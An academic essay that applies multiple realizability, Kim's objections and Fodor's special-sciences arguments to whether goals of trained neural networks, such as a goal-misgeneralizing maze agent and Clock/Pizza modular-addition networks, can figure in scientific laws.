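# Multiple Realizability, Causal Exclusion and Universality in the Explanation of Machine Goals

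## Goals and weights as two descriptions of one network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function performs a task well. Listing those numbers describes a trained network completely. People also describe trained networks by their goals, saying that a chess program tries to win or that a navigation program heads for the exit. It is not obvious how these two descriptions of the same object fit together.

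Philosophers of science have studied the same relation in other fields for more than fifty years, usually with pain and brain states, or temperature and molecules, as their examples. Very different physical states can amount to the same higher-level state, and the argument from multiple realizability concludes from this that higher-level sciences have laws of their own. Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument would, if sound, leave higher-level states with no effects of their own. Physicists' explanation of universality shows why systems that differ in their small-scale make-up can share large-scale behaviour. All three bear on whether a statement about a trained network's goal can be a scientific law or is only shorthand for one particular list of weights.

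### What is inside a trained network

An agent is a program that chooses actions, such as moves through a maze. At each step, a maze-solving agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 12,288 numbers in all. Its network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input *x*, a list of numbers, by its weights *W*, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function φ to the sums, so its output is φ(*Wx*). These outputs are the layer's activations, and they become the next layer's input. The final activations give a probability for each move the agent could make.

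The network's microstate is its full low-level description, made up of its weights and its activations for a given input. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with each picture.

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and changes accordingly. It starts with random weights and earns 10 points whenever it reaches a target object. The training algorithm then shifts the weights to make the moves that led to the reward more probable. The training distribution is the range of inputs the network meets in training, here mazes of many sizes, layouts and background textures. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the seed determines the initial weights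 and the mazes on which the agent trains. Two runs of the same code with different seeds produce quite different weights.

### An agent that reaches a yellow line

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in mazes where the target was always a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. After training, the agent also went to the line in new mazes. The descriptions "it seeks yellow things" and "it seeks lines" predicted the same moves in every training maze. When the researchers put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem.

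| Objects in the maze | If the agent seeks yellow things | If the agent seeks lines |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Goes to the line | Goes to the line |
| Yellow gem and red line | Goes to the gem | Goes to the red line |
| Yellow gem only | Goes to the gem | Has no target |
| Red line only | Has no target | Goes to the line |

More training of the same sort would not separate the two goals. If one engineer programs a reward for reaching anything yellow and another programs a reward for reaching any line, every route earns the same under both programs, because the only yellow target in the training mazes is also the only line. The training algorithm works from the rewards alone, so with the same seed it makes the same changes to the weights and both runs end in the same network. Whatever that network does when the gem and the red line appear must be explained by its architecture, the algorithm,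 the training pictures or the seed, since the two rewards never differed in training.

A record of training behaviour is a list of mazes with the moves that the agent made in them. It says nothing about red lines. To go further one needs a goal-level variable, a variable that says which goal a network pursues and leaves out how its weights and activations encode that goal. Call it *G*, with the values "yellow" and "line", and call the maze *S*. A goal-level law is a generalization that predicts behaviour from *G* and *S* and holds for new cases:

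behaviour = *f*(*G*, *S*)

In every training maze, *f*(yellow, *S*) equals *f*(line, *S*), so we cannot determine *G* from the record. The two values differ in the maze with the gem and the red line. A handful of such mazes would be enough to determine *G*, and the law would then cover every other layout, yellow objects of shapes that the agent has never encountered, and any other network with the same *G*, whatever its weights. Covering other networks is the demanding requirement, because a generalization about a single network might simply be a summary of its weights.

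### What it means for a network to have a goal

The word "goal" has to mean more than a habit of making certain moves. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by moving the reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the case of a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. If the water moves and the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence of a goal, because the rat has combined what it wants with new knowledge about where things are. A rat acting from habit would keep going to the old place. The maze agent passes a weak version of this test, since the line is somewhere new each time and a memorised series of turns would fail.

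One way to attribute goals is purely by predictive success. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it is optimising for that goal. The definition does not require the system to have any particular internal structure. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which people say "tries" to keep a room warm whether or not anything inside it represents that aim.

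For language models, they define a goal more strictly, as an internal state that is present before the action, can lead to different actions in different circumstances, and persists during the action. They gave a model a list of small programming tasks and recorded the outputs of 122 of its attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier in the text) just before it began one of the tasks. When they inserted this recording into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the recorded task there, in different code. Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches, so the success rates are generous. The experiment also concerns a different sort of goal from the maze agent's. The language model's sub-goals come from the prompt and change from one line of code to the next, so they are in the activations, whereas the maze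 agent's preference for yellow over lines comes from training and is in the weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either approach measures anything objective. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. However finely an observer describes a goal, a still finer description will fit the same behaviour. This makes it hard to name *the* goal of a network, but it does not make every choice between goals arbitrary. The gem and the red line, for example, lie in different places, and the agent goes to one of them. Because of the difficulty, a goal-level variable needs a stated set of alternatives and a stated range of situations in which they would lead to different behaviour.

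People routinely describe one device in several ways. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow an example in the tradition of the neuroscientist David Marr, in which a cash register adds by following some procedure on decimal or binary numerals, and gears or silicon carry out the procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on the study of networks' internal mechanisms, argues that no single level of description is uniquely mechanistic and that the most useful level depends largely on what researchers want to know. That is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the goal level has laws. Cash registers of every make add because engineers designed them to, but nobody designed the maze agent to prefer yellow.

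### Supervenience, realizer, law and kind

Properties of one sort supervene on properties of another sort when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco molecule by molecule. The copy must have the same colours in the same places, because the arrangement of colours supervenes on the arrangement of molecules. But it is not by El Greco, so authorship does not supervene on the molecules. If we copy the network's weights to a second computer and feed in the same pictures, the activations and move probabilities will be the same, so the copy cannot seek lines if the original seeks yellow things. The weights need not supervene on the goal, since changing one weight in the ninth decimal place alters the microstate but will almost certainly leave the goal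 unchanged.

Some descriptions of goals resemble authorship in that they depend on facts outside the thing described. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and they argue that the environment partly defines its goal. Two identical networks could then have different goals if their surroundings differed. A goal-level variable that records only what a network would do in each possible maze avoids this problem.

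A realizer is a lower-level state that, on a given occasion, makes a higher-level description true. A sprung metal bar and a sheet of glue can both realize "mousetrap", since each catches mice. Similarly, a microstate realizes "seeks yellow things" if it produces routes to yellow things. Different microstates can do this. For example, reordering the units in a layer and moving their weights with them changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Other differences are harder to classify. Screens make yellow by combining red and green, so one network might detect a yellow line by its red values and another by its green values. The two would behave alike in the training mazes but might behave differently when shown a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of their agents' apparent preference for colour over shape to which colour channel the agents rely on. Whether the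 two networks have the same goal therefore depends on which situations the goal description covers.

A law is more than a true generalization. "Everyone in this room is sitting" may be true, but it would stop being true if someone shouted "Fire!" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* contrasts such accidental truths with generalizations that support claims about cases that have not arisen, such as whether a match would light if someone struck it. It is likewise an accident that every yellow target in the training mazes is a line, since this is true only because the engineers put no yellow gems in them. "Agents with this value of *G* go to yellow objects" would be a law if it also held for mazes nobody has built and networks nobody has trained. Such a law could have exceptions. An agent that occasionally gets stuck in a corner need not refute it, just as one smoker who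 stays healthy does not refute the claim that smoking, other things being equal, causes cancer.

Laws need kinds, which are categories whose members are alike enough that observing some supports predictions about others. Brzović (2018), in *Natural Kinds*, lists the chemical elements among the standard examples. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure gold can predict it for the next, but measuring one object on a kitchen table doesn't support similar predictions about the others. Philosophers call a kind that supports such predictions projectible. Nelson Goodman posed the classic puzzle about projectibility. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet everyone expects emeralds examined later to be green. Quine (1969)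 tied projectibility to kinds by counting a predicate as projectible when it picks out a whole kind and nothing outside it, as "green" does among emeralds. He conceded that the underlying notion of similarity had dubious scientific standing.

Some descriptions of goals resemble the predicate "grue". "Seeks yellow lines in the training mazes and red lines everywhere else" is implausible, but it fits the training record perfectly. "Yellow-seeking network" is a projectible kind only if what researchers learn from some of these networks, such as how they choose between two yellow objects, also holds for others.

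### Three separate questions

People who disagree about goal-level laws can agree that goals supervene on microstates. Supervenience means only that two sorts of property vary together. It doesn't explain why they do, and it leaves three questions open.

Whether generalizations about goals are laws depends on whether networks with the same goal but different weights are similar enough to form a kind. If they share only the behaviour that led someone to group them, the next network in the group could do anything in a new maze.

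When the agent turns left towards the gem, its activations already suffice to produce the turn, so it is unclear whether the goal causes anything further. A generalization can be reliable even if what it mentions does not cause the outcome. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and attributing a goal to the agent might predict its moves in the same way. Conversely, a goal might cause behavior in one network without supporting predictions about any other.

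Two networks may differ in every weight and still take the same route. Even if a goal-level law were well confirmed, we would want to know why those differences don't affect the route, because the explanation would also indicate where the law breaks down. Engineers could use the gas laws before anyone had a good theory of molecules, but molecular theory explains why the laws fail at high pressure.

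The answers determine how anyone could predict a trained network's goals. If goal-level laws exist, and researchers know why those laws don't depend on the network's details, then a coarse theory might predict a network's goal from its training conditions, in the spirit of the "learning mechanics" that *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes. If no such laws exist, researchers have to study each network's mechanism, and may have to do so again whenever someone retrains it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold for a model trained with a different seed.

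Reading the mechanism might not reveal a goal either, because low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges. Behavioural tests also cannot always identify the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when good behaviour happens to serve that goal, and that a system that fails a test may have the right goal but lack the ability. The maze agent is an easier case because a gem and a red line are enough to tell its two candidate goals apart.

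## The argument from multiple realizability

In the 1960s some philosophers held that pain is a state of the brain, in the way that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. Hilary Putnam attacked this view in a 1967 paper later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He argued that the brains of animals that feel pain differ so much that the same physical state is unlikely to occur in all of them whenever they hurt. A higher-level state is multiply realizable if it could have several relevantly different realizers, and multiply realized if it actually has them.

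Two maze agents that start from different seeds may both seek yellow things yet share almost no weights, much as a human and an octopus may both feel pain despite having very different nervous systems. If Putnam's argument carries over to the agents, seeking yellow things cannot be the same as having a particular list of weights, and generalizations about yellow-seekers would have to leave the weights out.

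### Pain in mammals and octopuses

Putnam argued that a brain-state theorist would have to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. It would also have to be a law of nature that any extraterrestrial animal in pain is in that state. He admitted that such a state might be found. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure, so pain might have converged too. But the theory was meant to cover every psychological state, so it would be refuted if mammals and octopuses shared even one, such as hunger, that had a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a state.

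The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* condenses this into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is less damaging than it seems. David Lewis did the second in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his reply, "there is only one winning lottery number" seems to conflict with "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61", until someone adds that there is one winning number per week. Pain might likewise be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a plasma,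 and physicists still count it as a successful reduction. On Lewis's view, "seeks yellow things" could be one list of weights in the agent from seed 1 and another list in the agent from seed 2. Both identities might be true, but neither would help anyone predict what the agent from seed 3 will do.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described organisms with a machine table, which gives the probability of every next state and every movement for each combination of internal state and sensory inputs. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so a nervous system and an electronic circuit could both satisfy it. The goal-level variable *G* is the same type of thing, but much simpler. Putnam argued, without claiming to prove it, that this hypothesis was more plausible than the brain-state theory, because people attribute hunger from behaviour,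 and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry.

Putnam also made a concession that matters for goal-level laws. He wrote that hunger and thirst have similar effects in different species partly because of how people identify them. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it made no effort to drink. The same worry applies to "yellow-seeking agents go to yellow things". If a researcher labels agents yellow-seeking after watching them go to yellow gems, the generalization is true of them by definition. It becomes informative only when it predicts something the researcher did not use in applying the label, such as what the agents do when a wall blocks the shortest route.

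### Why Fodor thought money has no physical law

Putnam's argument concerned states. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended it to laws. The special sciences are all the sciences other than basic physics, such as psychology, economics and geology. A popular view at the time was that each of them would eventually reduce to physics, and Fodor spelled out what that would take. Suppose that a special science has the law

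S₁ → S₂

which says that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. To reduce it, physicists need a physical law P₁ → P₂ and two bridge laws, which connect the vocabularies of the two sciences:

S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, which says, roughly, that when two kinds of money have the same face value, people spend the worse kind and hoard the better. A monetary exchange may involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Every one of these exchanges is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. A physical description that covered all of them, however, would be a long list joined by "or":

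S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Fodor accepted that a statement like this could be true but denied that it could be a law, because the predicates in a law have to pick out kinds, and no physical kind has wampum exchanges, banknote exchanges and cheque signings as its members. He thought it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and another law that friction causes heat. But it does not seem to be a law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. Joining the two laws with "or" gives a true sentence, but what we learn about plants is no guide to friction. A complete list of every form of money that has ever existed would not be enough either, since a law also has to cover the forms of money that people could have used but never did.

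The argument is compatible with physicalism. Fodor accepted what he called token physicalism, the thesis that every individual event in a special science such as economics or psychology is a physical event. He rejected reductionism, which adds that every category in the special sciences matches a category in physics. Similarly, a goal can supervene on a network's microstate even if the networks with that goal have no interesting low-level feature in common.

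His account also explains why special-science laws have exceptions. Physical laws link most realizers of S₁ to some realizer of S₂. If one realizer has no such link, the law fails whenever S₁ takes that form, and physics explains why. For example, suppose nearly all yellow-seeking agents go to the gem, but one has weights that make it circle endlessly in wide corridors. Its weights explain the failure, and the generalization still holds for the others. An economist could remove all exceptions by treating each physical form of money as its own kind, with its own version of Gresham's law, but would then have nothing to say about money in general. Someone who wrote a separate exact law for each trained network would have the same problem.

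Fodor's argument relies on the idea that kinds are what laws are about and laws are what connect kinds, and he admitted that he did not know how to break out of this circle. A reader who does not share his sense of which categories are kinds will not be persuaded by the example of sunlight and friction.

### Does the small-scale detail explain anything?

The best-known example in this debate is even simpler, and comes from Putnam's 1975 paper *Philosophy and our mental life*. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The sizes and shapes explain this, since the diagonal of the peg's face is about 1.33 inches, too wide for the round hole. One could in principle calculate the same result from the positions of all the atoms. Putnam thought that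 such a calculation was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it buried the relevant facts under irrelevant ones and applied only to that peg.

In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) replied that giving too much explanation is different from giving none. It is a mistake to say that the peg fits because it is green, since its colour has no effect on whether it fits. Its atoms do have an effect, and although a description of them contains more than Putnam wanted to hear, someone else might have good reasons to want it. According to Sober, science values both the breadth of the general explanation and the depth of the detailed one. No objective rule ranks one above the other, so whether to describe what two pegs have in common or how they differ is a matter of taste.

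Sober was equally unimpressed by Fodor's objection to disjunctive laws, which are made of alternatives joined by "or". If each Aᵢ leads to a corresponding Bᵢ, and if P is equivalent to the list of As and Q to the list of Bs, then "if P then Q" follows. Sober could not see why this derivation fails to explain the higher-level law just because it contains long lists. Water at normal pressure boils at 101°C, at 102°C and so on, and we abbreviate this to "above 100°C". One could reply that boiling is the same physical process at all those temperatures, whereas the forms of money have little in common. Sober granted the difference but did not think it showed that laws cannot be disjunctive.

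For trained networks, the list has a practical problem. Every new seed can add a realizer that nobody has seen, so we can't predict what the next network will do from a list of the yellow-seeking networks to date. Sober would reply that this reflects the limits of our present knowledge and is no objection to reduction in principle. That is fair, but people who want goal-level laws mostly want them for networks that nobody has trained yet.

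His most useful point for this purpose concerns laws that hold only with some probability. Suppose that P has two realizers, A₁ and A₂, which lead to Q with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Then

Pr(Q given P) = p₁ × Pr(A₁ given P) + p₂ × Pr(A₂ given P)

The higher-level probability is an average weighted by how common each realizer is. Suppose half of all yellow-seeking agents detect yellow by its red values and reach a yellow gem in 98% of new mazes, while the other half use its green values and reach it in 70%. The generalization "yellow-seeking agents reach yellow gems" then has a probability of 84%. If a change in the background textures made nine agents in ten rely on red, the figure would rise to about 95%, although neither type of agent had changed. Sober doubted that a probability like this could express a law if laws have to stay the same over time. A stable goal-level law would need the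 realizers to have nearly equal probabilities, or their proportions to stay fixed.

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, objected that Sober asked what explains a single event, such as one person's lung cancer, whereas Putnam and Fodor were interested in types of event. A single event has only one realizer, so it cannot be multiply realized. Ross used Sober's own example of cigarettes that contain different carcinogens. Any one carcinogen explains some cases of lung cancer, but smoking explains most of them, and public health campaigns target smoking because stopping it prevents the disease whichever chemical is at work. On this account the detailed explanation covers too few cases, which is nearly the opposite of Sober's diagnosis.

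Ross relied on an account in which a cause is something one could change in order to change the effect. On this account, some causes fit their effects better than others. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red will peck at a scarlet card, but "scarlet made it peck" wrongly suggests that a crimson card would not. She also argued that a list of alternatives is a poor substitute for the general cause. Between 75 and 300 gene mutations cause retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, and scientists do not explain the disease by listing them. It is unclear what it would mean to intervene on a list, and the list does not explain why so many mutations have the same result.

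Ross's argument corrects Sober on an important point but leaves part of his conclusion intact. Once someone has chosen which cases to explain, which cause accounts for more of them is an objective matter, but the choice of cases still depends on their interests. If they want to explain why one maze agent turned left at one junction, the activations are enough. If they want to explain why agents that trained on yellow lines tend to go to yellow gems, the weights of one agent account for only one case. Ross also did not conclude that the best explanation is always at the higher level. The carcinogens have a higher-level cause in smoking, but the mutations behind retinitis pigmentosa have no equivalent. They all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, and this shared step, well below the level of the patient's symptoms, explains the disease.

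### Which differences between realizers count

All of these arguments assume that the realizers are relevantly different. Any two objects differ in some way, so without a test for relevance everything would be multiply realized and the arguments would lose their force. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed a test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things must belong to the same kind in one classification and to different kinds in another. The features that separate them in the second classification must be among those by which they do whatever groups them together in the first. The difference must also be more than the variation that the higher-level science already recognizes among members of its kind, as when one yellow-seeking agent is slightly slower than another.

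Under this test, two corkscrews of the same design that differ only in colour do not count as multiple realization, since colour plays no part in pulling corks. A corkscrew with two levers and one that the user simply pulls do count, because they remove the cork in different ways.

Trained networks offer an enormous number of differences of the red-and-blue sort, and reordering the units in a layer produces most of them. Take a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) of 512 units, whose output is *V*φ(*Wx*). Each hidden unit has a row of weights in *W*, through which it receives the input, and a column of weights in *V*, through which it affects the output. Swapping two units means swapping two rows of *W* and the same two columns of *V*, so the network adds up the same contributions in a different order. The 512 units can stand in

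512! = 512 × 511 × … × 2 × 1 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹⁶⁶

different orders. In general each gives a different list of weights, and they all compute the same function. With some choices of φ there are infinitely many more. If φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, then doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves every output the same.

These variations fail Polger and Shapiro's test. A unit's place in the list doesn't affect how the network turns a picture into a move, just as a corkscrew's colour doesn't affect how it pulls a cork. So a large difference between two networks' weights is, by itself, weak evidence that their shared goal is multiply realized. Some or all of the difference may come from order and scale, and a researcher would have to match up the units before comparing the rest.

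Philosophers have also asked whether one system could change its realizers over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the human brain, in which a different structure can take over a function after an injury. Some neural networks similarly compensate when researchers disable one of their parts.

### Clocks and pizzas

A harder case comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that some networks learn to do this with what was later called the Clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks of a similar structure often use a different algorithm.

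In the Clock algorithm, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The sum is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. Since the network stores positions as coordinates, it has to use the formula

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

and a similar one for the sine. These formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

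The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two positions. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. The midpoint "between" 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock, on the opposite side of the dial, and 1 + 1 is also 2. Opposite slices of the circle therefore stand for the same answer, and the network has to learn to treat them alike. For angles *A* and *B*, the midpoint is at

cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × (cos((*A* + *B*)/2), sin((*A* + *B*)/2))

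The expression in the second pair of brackets gives the midpoint's direction, which determines the answer. The factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the dial. The numbers 4 and 10 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Networks avoid this problem by placing the numbers on several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

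*The Clock and the Pizza* found sharp switches between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as the network's width and attention strength varied. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used more complicated methods. This looks like real multiple realization by Polger and Shapiro's test, because the networks all do modular addition but fall into different kinds when classified by algorithm, and the difference lies in how they add.

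*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes the last step. It argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, a whole number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, the sum 8 + 6 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and the only number on the dial with those remainders is 2. A dial with 59 positions cannot be split up exactly, because 59 is prime. But a group of units can respond to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so a unit active for one number is also active for the numbers four above and four below. This is close to knowing the remainder after division by 4. Other groups use other spacings, and the correct answer is the one they all support.

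To show this for pizzas, the 2025 work took one of the Pizza networks from 2023 and plotted three of its units, one from each of three groups. The plots showed the expected spacing and, after the inputs were reordered, looked almost identical to those of the simplest units in other networks. A plot of a Clock network looked much the same. This is good evidence that the abstract description fits both networks, but it does not show that the earlier distinction was wrong, because the Pizza network still averages positions and does worse on numbers that are nearly opposite. A stricter test would be to alter the activity of matching groups in the two networks and see whether their answers shift in the same way.

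Whether two networks count as the same therefore depends on the grain of the description, meaning how much detail it keeps:

| Description | One network with its units in two orders | A Clock network and a Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| List of weights | Different | Different |
| How it combines positions on a circle | Same | Different |
| Approximate remainder theorem | Same | Same |
| Answers to the sums, if both have learned the task | Same | Same |

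A defender of reduction could use the third row to argue that modular addition has a single mechanism. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a similar argument about brains in 1999. They thought that multiple realization seemed obvious only because philosophers described brain states in too much chemical detail, and that neuroscientists sort brain areas partly by function and find the same areas in different species. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, replied that a description loose enough to cover both a brain and an artificial network would effectively be a functional description, and what it described would itself be multiply realized. Similarly, if the approximate remainder theorem is the common mechanism for modular addition, then Clock and Pizza are two ways of realizing it, and the question of multiple realization arises again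 one level down.

Researchers therefore have to fix the grain at which they describe goals before they count realizers, because the grain also determines whether agents that rely on red values and agents that rely on green values share a goal. A very coarse grain makes goal-level laws easy to find but nearly empty. At a fine enough grain, the realizers differ so much that Jaegwon Kim doubted whether they could support any common law.

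### Two senses of autonomy

People often conclude from multiple realizability that the higher-level science is autonomous. McGrath and Russin distinguish two meanings of this. Ontological autonomy means that the higher-level categories are not identical to any lower-level ones. McGrath and Russin accept that this follows from multiple realization, given Fodor's premise that a kind cannot be a list of very different alternatives. Methodological autonomy, which means that researchers can and must study the higher level without looking at the lower one, does not follow.

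They illustrate the difference with chess. People play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so being a pawn cannot depend on having a particular shape. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy by examining the wood. But an observer who had to work out the rules by watching games would benefit from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row are the same size and shape, since that suggests that they all move in the same way. The clue might be missing with coconuts, but it is still useful where it exists. On this view, cognitive scientists are in the observer's position, because nobody has given them the rules of the mind.

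The mistaken inference from ontological to methodological autonomy has led to opposite conclusions. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks were at best implementations of the symbolic systems that psychologists already studied, which gave psychologists a reason to ignore them. Bechtel and Mundale made the same assumption, but they showed that neuroscience had taught psychologists a great deal and concluded that mental states could not be multiply realized. McGrath and Russin reject both arguments because studying one realizer closely can help us understand a state that has many. They allow that some other argument might favour a purely top-down psychology.

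Researchers who study a trained network's goal are also in the observer's position. They know which rewards the engineers programmed, but these do not determine which goal the network learned. If inspection showed that the maze agent responds only to red values, "seeks yellow things" would probably be the wrong value of *G*, and a researcher could test this with a red object that is not yellow. The networks that do modular addition are an even clearer case. They all give the right answers, so their answers could not have shown that there was more than one algorithm, and researchers had to look at individual units to find the description that Clock and Pizza networks share.

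## Kim's objection that varied realizers support no laws

Putnam and Fodor concluded that psychology has laws of its own because mental states have varied physical realizers. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted the variety but concluded that psychology has no general laws. If pain in humans and pain in octopuses have as little in common physically as Putnam thought, then what we learn from humans gives us no reason to expect the same of octopuses. By the same reasoning, even if a hundred trained networks that seek yellow things shared some habit, we would have no reason to expect it in another network whose weights implement yellow-seeking differently.

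### Jade is two minerals

People once took jade for a single mineral, but the name covers two, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Kim asked whether "Jade is green" could be a law. It looks like one because we may suppose that millions of samples have been green, and the generalization also covers unexamined stones. Any piece of jade would be either jadeite or nephrite, and green in either case.

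But if someone rechecks the records and finds that every sample was jadeite, the samples are still green pieces of jade, yet they are no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" turns out to be two generalizations, one well supported and the other untested.

Kim's general argument is that projecting from a mixed category would make evidence too cheap:

1. Observations of many Fs that are G confirm "All Fs are G".
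2. Each of these Fs is also a thing that is F or H, for any H we like. So if "F or H" is projectible, the same observations confirm "Everything that is F or H is G".
3. This second generalization implies "All Hs are G".
4. Whatever follows from a well-confirmed statement is itself well confirmed.
5. So we have confirmed "All Hs are G" without looking at a single H.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gave a medical version. Suppose that 50,000 people with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and that it helped them all. Each of them also has arthritis or lupus. If "has arthritis or lupus" were projectible, we could conclude from these cases that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although none of the 50,000 has lupus.

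Projection from a disjunctive kind fails only when the disjuncts are too dissimilar. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but "All emeralds are green" is still a law because African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that matter.

### From jade to pain

Fodor had said that a long list of physical states is not a kind, but his only reason was that such lists do not appear in laws. Kim supplied the missing reason, which is that mixed lists are not projectible. He then turned it against Fodor:

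1. As a matter of law, a creature is in pain exactly when it has one of the realizers of pain, say N₁ (in humans), N₂ (in reptiles) or N₃ (in Martians).
2. Regularities about pain hold because of regularities among its realizers.
3. The realizers are at least as dissimilar as jadeite and nephrite, so "N₁ or N₂ or N₃" is not projectible.
4. So pain is not projectible either, and there are no laws about pain in general.

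For example, psychologists might confirm in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. This is true of humans because of how their brains are wired. Martians have different wiring, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect that such pains would make them anxious.

Some functionalists reply that pain is a single, more abstract property, that of having some state that plays a certain role, such as resulting from injury and leading to avoidance. Kim answered that if N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the states that play this role, then having a state that plays it is the same as being in N₁ or N₂ or N₃, so the abstract property is as mixed as the list of states.

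Kim also argued more directly from causal powers, meaning what things can bring about. Scientific kinds group things by these powers. Kim held that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer on that occasion, since otherwise new powers would appear at the higher level with no lower-level explanation. Pains with different realizers therefore have different powers and belong to different kinds.

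The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of this pattern that Colin Klein took from materials science in 2008. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but few if any discoveries about brittle steel also hold for brittle glass.

Kim thought that what survives is a set of local laws. Within one type of structure *S*, such as the human nervous system, a mental state *M* may have a single realizer *P*:

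*S* → (*M* ↔ *P*)

Researchers could then explain human psychology by human physiology and reptile psychology by reptile physiology. Kim called this local reduction. A general theory of pain would be like a general theory of jade, which would consist of separate theories of jadeite and nephrite.

Critics objected that even a species is too broad a category, because human brains differ and one brain changes with age and injury. Kim replied that neuroscientists search for species-wide mechanisms because they believe, probably with good reason, that humans are similar enough for the search to succeed. If humans varied too much, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, but the categories might become too narrow to be worth studying. On this view, there is a science of human psychology because people happen to be sufficiently alike.

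### Fodor's reply

Fodor replied in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997), denying that pain must share the defects of the list of its realizers, even if creatures are in pain exactly when they have an item on the list. As Loewer explains in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009), Fodor holds that whether evidence supports a generalization depends on the terms used to state it as well as on the things it covers. "Pain" names a kind in psychology, but the list of realizers does not name a kind in any science. So the instances of a generalization about pain can support it without supporting the corresponding generalization about the list.

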